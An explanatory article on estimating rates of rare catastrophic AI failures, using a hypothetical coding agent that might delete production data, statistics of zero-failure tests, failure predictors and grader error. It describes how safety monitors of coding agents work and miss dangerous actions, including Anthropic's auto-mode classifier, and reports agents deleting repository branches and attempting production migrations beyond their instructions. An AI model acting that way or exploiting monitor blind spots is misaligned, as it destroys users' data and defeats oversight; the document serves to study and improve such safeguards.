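# Estimating rare catastrophic AI failures from common ones

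## Why rare severe failures cannot be counted directly

Developers test an AI system on a sample of tasks before releasing it and record the failures, most of which are minor. The decision to release depends largely on severe failures, whose harm is so large and hard to reverse that even one matters, but testing usually produces few or none. Researchers have investigated in several ways whether the many minor failures provide enough information to estimate the rate of severe ones. Much of the theory predates modern AI. Medical statisticians worked out what a doctor can conclude about a side effect that no patient has yet had, and engineers of flight-control and nuclear software argued over how anyone could show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours.

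Research in this area often uses a per-instance failure predictor, which is a model or rule that gives the probability that an AI system will fail on a particular input or run. A developer can fit one to common failures because there are enough of them to learn from. It is hard to extend its predictions to a failure with a very low base rate (the share of all inputs or runs in which the failure occurs), because there may be no cases to check them against.

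Suppose a company plans to release a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks by itself, editing files and running commands on a user's machine. The agent will do 10 million tasks a month. The company tested it on 10,000 tasks, and in 200 of them it changed files that nobody had asked it to change. It never deleted production data, the live records a user's business runs on, in these tests, but nothing in its design rules this out.

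### What a clean test excludes

The 200 file changes give a good estimate of their rate, 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7% to 2.3%. The test had no deletions, so their rate needs a different calculation. If the agent deletes production data in a fraction p of tasks, independently from one task to the next, the chance that n tasks all pass without a deletion is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

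Statisticians know this as the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) traces it to papers of the early 1980s, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* repeated it for surgeons who reported no deaths in their own series of operations. For the coding agent, the bound is 3 in 10,000, so at 10 million tasks a month it could still make up to 3,000 deletions a month on average. To show a rate below 1 in 10 million, or one deletion a month on average, the company would need about 30 million tasks without a deletion, which is three months of the agent's entire expected workload.

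The bound is no forecast. It marks the worst rate that the test leaves reasonably open, and a great many lower rates fit the same result:

| True deletion rate | Deletions a month | Chance that 10,000 test tasks show none |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 99.9% |

A test of this size cannot tell apart an agent that destroys one customer's data a month and one that destroys a hundred customers' data.

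The bound may be weaker still, because the rule treats every test task as an independent draw. If the company wrote its 10,000 tasks by filling in 200 templates, and the agent behaves the same way on all tasks from one template, then the test is closer to 200 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 1.5%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier results on safety-critical software in which small departures from independence changed the conclusions significantly.

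The best-known modern use of this calculation is for self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. RAND, a policy research organisation, calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it does no worse. That figure is 3 divided by the human rate. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Fortune (2016) quoted the study's co-author Susan Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety.

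### What a graded signal adds

Each of the 10,000 tasks gave one yes-or-no observation about deletion, and all 10,000 were no. This count discards differences that an engineer would notice in the logs. In one run, the agent tidied a text file in an otherwise empty folder. In another, it had the password to the live database, wrote a command that would have erased a table, and then ran a different command. A per-instance failure predictor would give these two runs very different probabilities of deletion.

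Suppose the estimated probability of a deletion is practically zero for 9,990 of the tasks and 1 in 1,000 for each of the other ten. The expected number of deletions in the test is then 0.01, which gives an estimated base rate of 0.01/10,000, or 1 in a million. The forecast for a month is therefore ten deletions, whereas counting gave only an upper limit of 3,000.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the predictor's calibration, which is how closely its probabilities match observed frequencies. If each of the ten risky tasks really had a 1 in 100 chance of a deletion, the forecast is too low by a factor of ten. The test would probably not have exposed the error, because all ten tasks would still finish without a deletion about 90% of the time.

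### Scale, severity and distribution shift

Getting from test results to a forecast for real use can involve several inferences at once, and they rest on different assumptions.

Scale extrapolation means estimating how often the same kind of failure occurs over many more inputs than the developer tested, here from the deletion risk in 10,000 tasks to the deletion risk in 10 million. It requires that test tasks and real tasks come from the same distribution. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) state this assumption formally in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, then use the riskiest queries in a small test set to forecast how risky the riskiest queries will be in a set up to a thousand times larger. Scale extrapolation also requires that the pattern among the tested tasks continues into rarer ones. It may not continue if there is a separate failure mode, with its own cause and triggering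 inputs. A failure mode triggered by one task in a million will most likely not appear in a test of 10,000.

Severity extrapolation means estimating a worse kind of failure from milder kinds that testers observed, such as estimating database deletions from the 200 file changes. It requires a link between the two, such as a common cause or a stable proportion of mild cases that escalate. If the agent alters files because it misjudges the scope of a request, the same misjudgement may one day lead it to delete a database. If it alters them because a formatting tool runs at every save, the 200 cases have no bearing on deletion, and repairing the formatter does not reduce that risk. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) warns against basing safety claims for self-driving cars on the trend in disengagements, the occasions when a human driver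 takes over.

Test records also have to show the type of each failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by missing a danger or by braking unnecessarily. They find that a log that records failures but not their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

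Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or conditions in testing and those in use. The company tested its agent in a sandbox with made-up data, but users will give it real credentials and partly documented systems to work with. To correct for this, the company must know how the mix of tasks differs, assume that each type of task is equally dangerous in both settings, and have tested every type that matters. Using tasks from a beta trial or replaying real conversations reduces the difference, though users' habits keep changing afterwards.

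Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing is needed when an assessor is unsure about the effect of such a shift. In their example, a self-driving car has driven 69 million miles in city A without a fatality, which is enough, combined with strong prior evidence, to show that it is as safe there as human drivers. An assessor who is certain that the car is no more dangerous in city B can count the same miles for B. At 99% certainty, the car needs about 19 million more miles in B. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than it needed in A, because the strong prior evidence applied to A and only the weaker belief about the comparison carries over to B. The figures are the same if A and B are two versions of the software, which is closer to the situation of a company that keeps updating its agent.

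### Randomness over inputs and randomness over outputs

A base rate of one deletion in a million tasks can arise in different ways. One task in a million might contain a trigger that makes the agent delete the data every time. Or every task might carry the same one-in-a-million chance, because the agent chooses its words and commands partly at random. If the risk is spread evenly, rerunning the 10,000 test tasks a thousand times each would produce about ten deletions. If the risk comes from rare triggers, there is a 99% chance that the test set contains none, in which case the same ten million runs would produce no deletions.

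Evaluations have mostly varied the inputs and taken only one or a few outputs for each. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much this misses. They gave five small open-weight models 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, and had an automatic judge score the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer, 1.6% of requests produced a harmful one. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74.0% of requests produced at least one harmful answer. The same change raised the figure from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

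The judge's errors may account for part of the rise. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of safe requests as unsafe if each request were sampled 10,000 times. Any estimate of a rare failure rate needs a detector whose error rate is lower than the failure rate.

Jones and colleagues define the elicitation probability of an input as the probability that a single output sampled from the model for that input shows a given behaviour. This is written p(x) = P[B(o) = 1], where o is a random output to the input x and B(o) equals 1 if the output shows the behaviour. For the coding agent, x includes the user's request and the starting state of the files and permissions, and o is the whole run that follows. Each exact input has its own elicitation probability, and Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request could shift it by several orders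 of magnitude.

From the elicitation probabilities p_1, …, p_n of n inputs, Jones and colleagues build three measures of risk. Worst-query risk is the largest of them, max p_i. Behaviour frequency is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold τ, so it counts only inputs that produce the behaviour fairly reliably. Aggregate risk is the probability that at least one of the n inputs produces the behaviour when the model answers each of them once:

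1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

These measures can give very different results for the same set of queries. If each of a million queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, worst-query risk is one in a million and behaviour frequency is zero at any threshold above that. But the chance that all million pass safely is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%, so the aggregate risk is about 63%. If instead one query has an elicitation probability of 0.63 and the rest have none, aggregate risk is about the same, but worst-query risk is 0.63, and anyone who finds that query can repeat it until it produces the failure. Aggregate risk is the relevant measure for accidental deletions, where each user runs a task once, while worst-query risk matters more against an attacker who can retry.

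Angell and colleagues use the same figures, a million queries a day at one in a million, to argue that a model would produce one harmful output a day on average. This expected number, the sum of the p_i, exceeds the 63% chance of at least one harmful output because some days have more than one. The expected number is often more informative for a system in heavy use. At one deletion per million tasks, the coding agent's aggregate risk over a month is above 99.99%. Doubling the rate would barely change that risk but would raise the expected number of deletions from ten to twenty.

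### The limits of testing

Two 1993 papers made the classic case that testing alone cannot demonstrate very high reliability. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, came from NASA, where a typical requirement was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. A single copy under test would take more than a million years on average to fail once. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

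Butler and Finelli then asked whether extrapolation could replace waiting for failures. The failure rate falls as programmers repair each fault that appears. In one experiment, it fell from 0.98 per input to below 0.001 over six stages of repair. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these rates and extended it to the target rate. According to this projection, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years of running to appear.

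Another approach was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion executions. But testers cannot confirm independence at such low failure rates. Suppose each version fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. Independence would then predict a joint failure rate of around 10⁻¹⁰, but suppose the actual rate is 10⁻⁷. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the engineers would certify the system as hundreds of times safer than it is. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption on programs that failed often enough to check it. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence predicts.

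Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can reveal errors in a model of failures where failures are common enough to observe, but cannot confirm that the model is right where failures are too rare to observe. This limit also applies to extrapolation methods for AI.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result with Bayesian statistics, which uses test results to update a prior distribution (what the assessor believes about the failure rate before the test). If the assessor starts in ignorance, a program that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t. The coding agent has passed 10,000 tasks, so this assessor would give it an even chance of passing the next 10,000, which it will get through in about 43 minutes of use.

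This argument depends partly on how long testing takes, which is less of an obstacle for AI systems. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time, and a coding agent comes close to this because a company can run thousands of copies at once. Thirty million test tasks would then cost money but would not take centuries. However, a person or a program still has to check every outcome, the tasks still have to resemble real ones, and the old results may not apply to each new version of the agent.

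### What prior evidence and structure can contribute

The reply to the 1993 argument is that assessors rarely begin in ignorance. Winkler and colleagues work through a case in which 167 patients received a new X-ray contrast agent and none had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk, twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15%. They then build a prior whose average is the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below five times that. Updating this prior with the same 167 patients gives an upper bound of 0.11% and an average estimate of 0.022%.

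Using an "uninformative" prior does not avoid the need to choose. Statisticians have several standard ones, which normally give similar answers but diverge when no failures have been observed. For the coding agent, a uniform prior reproduces the ceiling of 3,000 deletions a month, the commonly used Jeffreys prior lowers it to about 1,900, and more extreme priors in the same family bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

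Zhao and colleagues ask less of the assessor. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, needs only a partial belief, such as a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε. It then takes the least favourable prior compatible with that belief. To claim a rate below p after n clean trials, the least favourable prior puts all of θ at ε and the remainder just above p, which gives a confidence of

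θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

By the classical rule, a self-driving car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. With 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough. With only 10% prior confidence, 476 million are needed.

Under the formula, if the company is 90% confident before testing that deletions by its coding agent occur in no more than one task in a billion, it needs about 7.5 million clean tasks, rather than 30 million, to claim a rate below 1 in 10 million. But the 10,000 tasks it actually ran would raise its confidence only from 90% to 90.01%. Nearly all of that confidence would come from the prior, so the prior needs its own evidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when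 this evidence is weak and test outcomes may depend on one another, a conservative assessor's confidence can eventually fall as clean runs accumulate.

A good track record is limited evidence that a new version will meet its reliability target. If all n earlier versions met the target, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next version a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting it, provided it resembles the earlier ones. After five successes, that probability is 6/7.

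They see more promise in placing the safety-critical function in a simple, separate subsystem, so that nobody has to prove the complex part extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time allowed no claim better than one failure in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, and plants relied on separate, redundant protection for the rest. For the coding agent, the separate subsystem could be a gate that blocks any command deleting production data until the user confirms it. If the agent attempts a deletion in at most 1 task in 10,000 and the gate lets through at most 1 attempt in 1,000, the rate of completed deletions is at most 1 in 10 million. By the rule of three, about 30,000 tasks with no attempted deletion support the claim about the agent, and 3,000 staged attempts, all blocked, support the claim about the gate. (Each claim holds at 95% confidence, so the two together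 hold at 90% or better.) This takes 33,000 trials instead of 30 million, provided that the gate is as reliable against the agent's real attempts as against the staged ones. If the strange commands the agent composes in its worst runs are also the ones the gate fails to recognise, the saving disappears, for the same reason that Butler and Finelli distrusted voting programs.

The same condition affects attempts to find usable structure inside the AI model. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that developers need to estimate the rate of catastrophic inputs even when these are too rare for anyone to find one. In its example, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active together, each active on 1 input in 100. Multiplying gives a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to measure by sampling. But multiplying assumes that the features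 are independent. If they always activated together, the probability would be 1 in 100. The Center reported that its methods had not yet outperformed baselines that use importance sampling, in which a tester samples inputs likely to cause failures more often than they would normally occur, then weights the results to recover the true rate.

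## Building a failure predictor and testing it at low base rates

The forecast of ten deletions a month assumed that the company already had a per-instance failure predictor. The company could build one in several ways, which differ in what inputs the predictor uses and how early it can make a prediction.

*What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) describes an assessor as an external model that predicts how another system will score on an input before that system runs. The assessor is trained on past test results. Each row of data holds the features of an input, the features of the system that attempted it and the resulting score, so one assessor can learn from the results of many systems. For the coding agent, the input would be the user's request and the starting state of the files and permissions. The company could then refuse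 a risky task, or pass it to a person, before the agent starts.

In their regression experiments, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that an assessor could predict squared error better if it was trained on a logistic error, which levels off for very large mistakes. They suggest that the largest mistakes tend to be noise. Severe failures are also outliers, so a company that trained its assessor this way could make it discount the cases it most needs to predict.

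A predictor can also compare what a task demands with what the system can do. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rubrics that each place a task on a scale from 0 to "5 or above". The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, fields of knowledge, and incidental sources of difficulty such as the volume of a question. A language model applied the rubrics to ADeLe, a collection of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A system's ability on each scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. A system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the system's ability there is only 2. This prediction can also be made before the run starts. But the scales measure ability, and none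 of them represents a tendency to exceed the scope of a request. Zhou and colleagues invite others to add scales for propensities and safety.

A monitor reads a run in progress, so it can use what the agent has done so far. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in commercial use in Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. In incidents Anthropic logged internally, an agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and attempted migrations against a production database. In auto mode, a classifier checks shell commands and other potentially harmful actions before they run. It reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might persuade the classifier to approve a bad action, and tool outputs, where an attacker could plant instructions.

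A fast first stage flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second stage re-examines everything it flags, cutting false alarms to 0.4%. Anthropic measured these rates on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The full system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. Anthropic made auto mode the default for its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans in August 2026, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

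### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Researchers usually score failure predictors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk than a randomly chosen successful run, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Zhou and colleagues built three predictors for each of 15 language models. One used the demand levels, one was a Llama model fine-tuned on the text of the questions, and one used word embeddings, which are numerical summaries of text. The researchers tested all three on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks withheld from training, and on whole benchmarks withheld from training. The table gives the average AUROC, with the calibration error in brackets. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed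 success rates among questions with similar predictions.

| Input to the predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
| Question text (fine-tuned Llama) | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |

On familiar tasks, the embeddings look nearly as good as the demand levels, but on new benchmarks they do slightly worse than guessing. The demand levels hold up better, though less so for the strongest model. AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks for OpenAI's o1, and from 0.88 to 0.83 for the older GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to ADeLe having too few questions hard enough to challenge the best models. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary that followed the work's publication in *Nature*, gives an accuracy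 of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. In the preprint, 0.88 is a different quantity, GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks.

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) scores a predictor and an AI system as a pair, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable but useless. It rejects the inputs that the predictor rates riskiest, then plots the system's accuracy on the rest against the share rejected. A user who can tolerate a 5% error rate can read off the plot the largest share of inputs the system can accept within that limit.

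Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 492 pairs, each combining one of 41 language models with one of 12 text-based assessors. Most assessors performed close to chance, and the best reached an AUROC of about 0.7. The accepted share dropped sharply when the tolerance went from 20% to 10%, and results were worse on a benchmark the assessors had not been trained on. At tolerances stricter than 5%, the accepted share was close to zero for every pair, which they note is a problem where AI systems pose catastrophic risks. A tolerance of one deletion in 10 million tasks is 500,000 times stricter than 5%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because even the best of these models got a quarter of the questions wrong, whereas deletions are rare to begin with.

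### Task difficulty, model ability and the run itself

Papers on monitors for AI agents often report AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94. Two autumn 2026 studies from North Carolina State University, which share an author, examined what those scores reflect.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) starts with two programming tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that assigns a risk of 0.1 to every run of the easy task and 0.9 to every run of the hard task has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs, even though it uses no information from the runs themselves. Among runs of the same task, its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

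The score across all runs is the pooled AUROC. The within-task AUROC compares only runs of the same task by the same model. If w is the share of failure–success pairs that come from the same task and model, then

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × AUROC across all other pairs

In the study's main data sets, w was at most 0.07%, and on a separate benchmark of non-coding tasks it reached 0.16%. Even on that benchmark, improving a monitor from guessing to perfect discrimination within tasks would raise its pooled AUROC by less than 0.001.

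On 80,036 coding runs by three Llama models, a score based only on how often each model failed each task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945. Predictors that read the run reached a within-task AUROC of 0.52 after two turns, 0.54 after five and 0.65 after twenty. On 67,074 runs by a stronger model, within-task AUROC stayed at about 0.5 through twenty turns. The researchers also rebuilt Automata, the monitor with the highest published score they had found. Their version matched the published pooled result of about 0.80 on complete runs of one benchmark, but had a within-task AUROC of 0.51 after one turn. In a simulation with a fixed amount of compute, stopping doubtful runs early helped only at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93.

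Failures were easier to predict in weaker agents. Across 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. A predictor learned from weaker agents may therefore work poorly on stronger ones.

*Doomed from the Start* reports that a model's internal activations predict eventual failure before its behaviour becomes comparably informative. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tried this with two open models and found within-task AUROCs of about 0.51 on average, where 0.5 is chance. They suggest that early success with activations may come from recognising hard tasks, although their data could not rule out a weak signal. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that an outside monitor halfway through a run had an AUROC of 0.68, against 0.56 for the agent's own stated confidence. By the end, the agent's confidence had an AUROC of 0.93, against 0.81 for the monitor.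 However, the halfway point is known only after a run ends, and giving a monitor exactly half a run provides a clue to the run's total length. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested Automata a quarter of the way through each run, its AUROC was 0.63. When they tested it at a fixed turn that showed it a similar amount of the run, its AUROC was 0.57.

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) also separated out model ability. It used runs in which seven recent models each attempted the same 500 software issues once, and tested predictors on the 2,840 runs still going at step 20. The paper's within-issue score compares different models on the same issue.

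| Basis of the score | Pooled AUROC | Within-issue AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the issue for other models | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Which model ran | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| The run so far | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Among runs on the same issue, knowing which model produced the run predicted failure better than reading the run did. The run-based predictors also did worse than chance, at 0.42, on pairs where the generally stronger model failed and the weaker one succeeded. A predictor that picked up signs of trouble in the run should do better than chance on those pairs. Adding the predictors' scores to issue difficulty and model identity changed the pooled AUROC by an amount statistically equivalent to zero in all 18 configurations. The predictors were fairly simple text classifiers and a small fine-tuned language model, tested on a single benchmark, so a stronger monitor might find more.

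Shi and Assunção propose three tests:

- Report within-issue AUROC beside the pooled figure, and compare both with scores that use only issue difficulty, model identity or run length.
- Before crediting a gain to switching models, check whether chance alone would produce it, and test the switching rule on new runs.
- Count an alarm as useful only if the response to it, for example a second attempt, repairs the failure, and give every alternative the same number of attempts.

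Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues would add the value of w to any report and measure monitors after a fixed number of turns.

A within-task AUROC of 0.5 is not necessarily a problem when estimating a base rate. The base rate is the average elicitation probability across tasks, so a predictor that gave every task its exact probability would forecast the number of deletions as well as possible. It would still score 0.5 within each task, because it would give every run of a task the same number. On 6,727 runs in the Esfandyaridoulabi study, a predictor based on the same model's other attempts at the task had a mean squared error of 0.103, and adding the full current run left that error essentially unchanged. A gate that has to stop a deletion, however, does need information about the run.

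The company should worry more that these predictors forecast whether an agent will complete its task, rather than whether it will cause harm. An easy task can still be dangerous. For example, an agent will usually succeed at clearing old records from a live database, but this is one of the tasks most likely to destroy data.

### Why good ranking is not enough

Suppose a monitor flags 95% of the runs in which the coding agent deletes production data, and 1% of the runs in which it does not. Suppose also that deletions occur in 1 run in 100,000. The agent's 10 million runs a month then include 100 deletions. The monitor flags 95 of them, along with about 100,000 harmless runs, so about one flag in 1,050 is real. In general, with sensitivity s, false-alarm rate f and base rate b, the share of flags that are real is

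sb / [sb + f(1 − b)]

This monitor has an AUROC of 0.97, which would stay the same if half of all runs ended in a deletion. In that case, 99% of its flags would be real. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 105,000 for half of its flags to be real.

If 1 action in 100,000 were dangerous, auto mode's published error rates would make about one block in 480 correct. Anthropic can tolerate this when blocking actions, because the agent usually only has to retry once after a false alarm. But a company that used the number of blocks as its count of dangerous actions would overestimate their rate by a factor of about 400.

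AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every probability by ten leaves AUROC unchanged but cuts the forecast from ten deletions a month to one. A forecast needs calibration, and the usual measures of calibration are too coarse for rare events. Here, a predictor that gives every run a probability of zero has a calibration error and a mean squared error of only 1 in 100,000, the observed deletion rate. Both errors look almost perfect, even though the predictor forecasts no deletions. The demand-level predictor's calibration error of 0.01 was very good for models that failed at least 16% of the questions, but it is a thousand times the base rate here.

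Pacchiardi and colleagues also report a rescaled score that avoids part of this problem by giving 0 to a predictor that always predicts the average rate and 1 to a perfect predictor. Only a few of their pairs scored near 0.15.

### Errors in the grader

All of these measures take for granted that someone knows which runs failed. Language models now do much of this grading, and their mistakes can outnumber the events. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system at Pinterest that estimates every day what share of views goes to content that breaks a given rule. If the true rate is θ and the grader has sensitivity r and false-positive rate f, the measured rate is

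m = rθ + f(1 − θ)

When both θ and f are 0.1%, about half of the measured violations are false. Missed violations distort the result much less. A grader that misses one violation in ten lowers the estimate by about a tenth, however rare the violations are.

The imbalance is far worse for the coding agent. Suppose deletions occur in one run in a million, and the grader wrongly reports a deletion in one of every 10,000 harmless runs. Then 10 million runs would contain about ten deletions and 1,000 false reports, so a predictor fitted to these labels would mostly learn to predict the grader's mistakes.

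Solving the equation for the true rate gives θ = (m − f)/(r − f), the Rogan–Gladen correction. For rare events, m and f are almost equal. With perfect sensitivity, the measured rate in the example is about 101 per million, of which 100 are false positives. A 2% error in the estimate of f could triple the answer or make it negative. To estimate f with a standard error of about one in a million, the company would have to check the grader's verdicts on about 100 million harmless runs.

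This breakdown also occurs at much higher failure rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to estimates of how often language models recommend items that are not in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the grader's specificity (one minus its false-positive rate) was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The grader's overall error also varied from 2% on one catalogue to 22% on another, so a company cannot safely assume that the error it measures on one type of task applies to others.

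Graders can also miss failures. *Catching One in Five* examined a language-model judge of agents that handle customer transactions and found that it caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. On one data set the judge reported no failures, so the correction had no detections to use. A reported rate of zero from such a judge sets no upper bound on the true rate unless people also label some of the runs. For deletions, comparing the database before and after each run would be more reliable than asking a model to read the log.

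### Checks before extrapolating

The company's forecast rests on the ten tasks with the highest scores, so their calibration matters most. The company can run each of them 1,000 times in the sandbox, 10,000 runs in all. If the predicted chance of 1 in 1,000 is right, about ten runs will end in a deletion. If the true chance is 1 in 100, about a hundred will. (A predictor trained on a set enriched with failures will usually give probabilities that are too high for ordinary use, and needs correcting first.)

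Good calibration on high-scoring tasks does not show that the low scores are accurate. If the other 9,990 tasks have an average risk of 1 in 100,000 instead of practically zero, they add 0.1 expected deletions to the test, ten times as many as the ten risky tasks. The monthly forecast then rises from 10 to 110 deletions. By the rule of three, the company would need 300,000 runs of low-scoring tasks without a deletion to rule out an average risk that high.

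A low score is reassuring only if the predictor can detect dangers that were absent from its training data. The company can test this by withholding a failure mode, much as Zhou and colleagues withheld whole benchmarks. For example, it removes every case in which the agent used a password it happened to find, trains the predictor on the remaining failures, and checks the failure probabilities the predictor assigns to the removed cases. It then repeats this for each known mode. All runs of the same task or template must stay on the same side of the split, or the predictor can score well by identifying the task. The test covers only known failure modes, which may be easier to detect than undiscovered ones.

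People should also review the positives. In the example with 1,000 false reports, a small team could read every report in a few weeks, whereas measuring the grader's false-positive rate precisely enough would take 100 million checks. At Pinterest, when the measured rate jumps, experts examine the positives that contribute most to the estimate before anyone accepts the rise as real. They usually find borderline material rather than harmless content. The coding agent's false reports may likewise include near misses, such as the deletion of a test database, and these near misses are useful for training the predictor.

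Reviewing only the grader's reports won't uncover the deletions it missed. To estimate how many it misses, the company can stage deletions and count how many the grader reports. If it reports 80 of 100 staged deletions, and reviewers confirm eight real ones among its reports from 10 million runs, the estimate is ten real deletions in those runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 20. This estimate holds only if the grader detects real deletions as readily as staged ones.

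## What accident records show about predicting severe failures from mild ones

The company cannot check whether its agent's 200 unrequested file changes predict deletions, because it has never seen a deletion. Other fields can make a similar check. Road engineers have records of both near-crashes and crashes, and mining regulators have records of both small injuries and deaths. Space shuttles had flown with damaged seals several times before a seal failure destroyed Challenger. In these records, mild events sometimes helped people predict severe ones and sometimes falsely reassured them.

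### Near-crashes and crashes

A junction can go years without a particular kind of crash, which is too long to wait to find out whether its layout is dangerous. Near-crashes, which traffic engineers call conflicts, are far more frequent. Engineers score each conflict by how close it came to a crash, measured in seconds. One measure, time to collision, is the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their speed and course. Another, post-encroachment time, is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there.

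The older method was to count conflicts and multiply by a fixed ratio of crashes to conflicts. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) explains how extreme-value methods avoid the need for this ratio. An analyst measures the margins of many encounters, fits a curve to the smallest ones, and extends the curve to zero, where the vehicles touch. The analyst can then calculate the probability of a crash from the part of the curve at or beyond zero, without using crash records.

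Suppose two junctions each have 100 encounters a day with a margin below 1.5 seconds. At the first, nearly all of these margins are between 1.2 and 1.5 seconds, while at the second they are spread evenly from 1.5 down to 0.1. A fixed ratio of crashes to encounters gives both junctions the same crash forecast, but a curve fitted to the margins gives the second a much higher one.

Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) tested this approach on right-angle collisions at twelve junctions with traffic lights. *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, a Purdue University report on the same work, describes the data as eight-hour recordings of traffic. The researchers fitted curves to post-encroachment times and compared the resulting crash estimates with each junction's crash history. At seven of the twelve, the estimate was within the confidence interval around the historical count.

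This is only a modest success, because confidence intervals around small counts are wide. If a junction has had four crashes, the 95% interval for its long-run average over the same period runs from about 1 to 10, so an estimate of nine would fall inside it. Perfectly accurate estimates would have fallen inside the 95% intervals at eleven or twelve of the junctions. Some of the misses probably come from the short recordings. Eight hours is less than a thousandth of a year, and one or two unusually close calls in that time could change the forecast a great deal.

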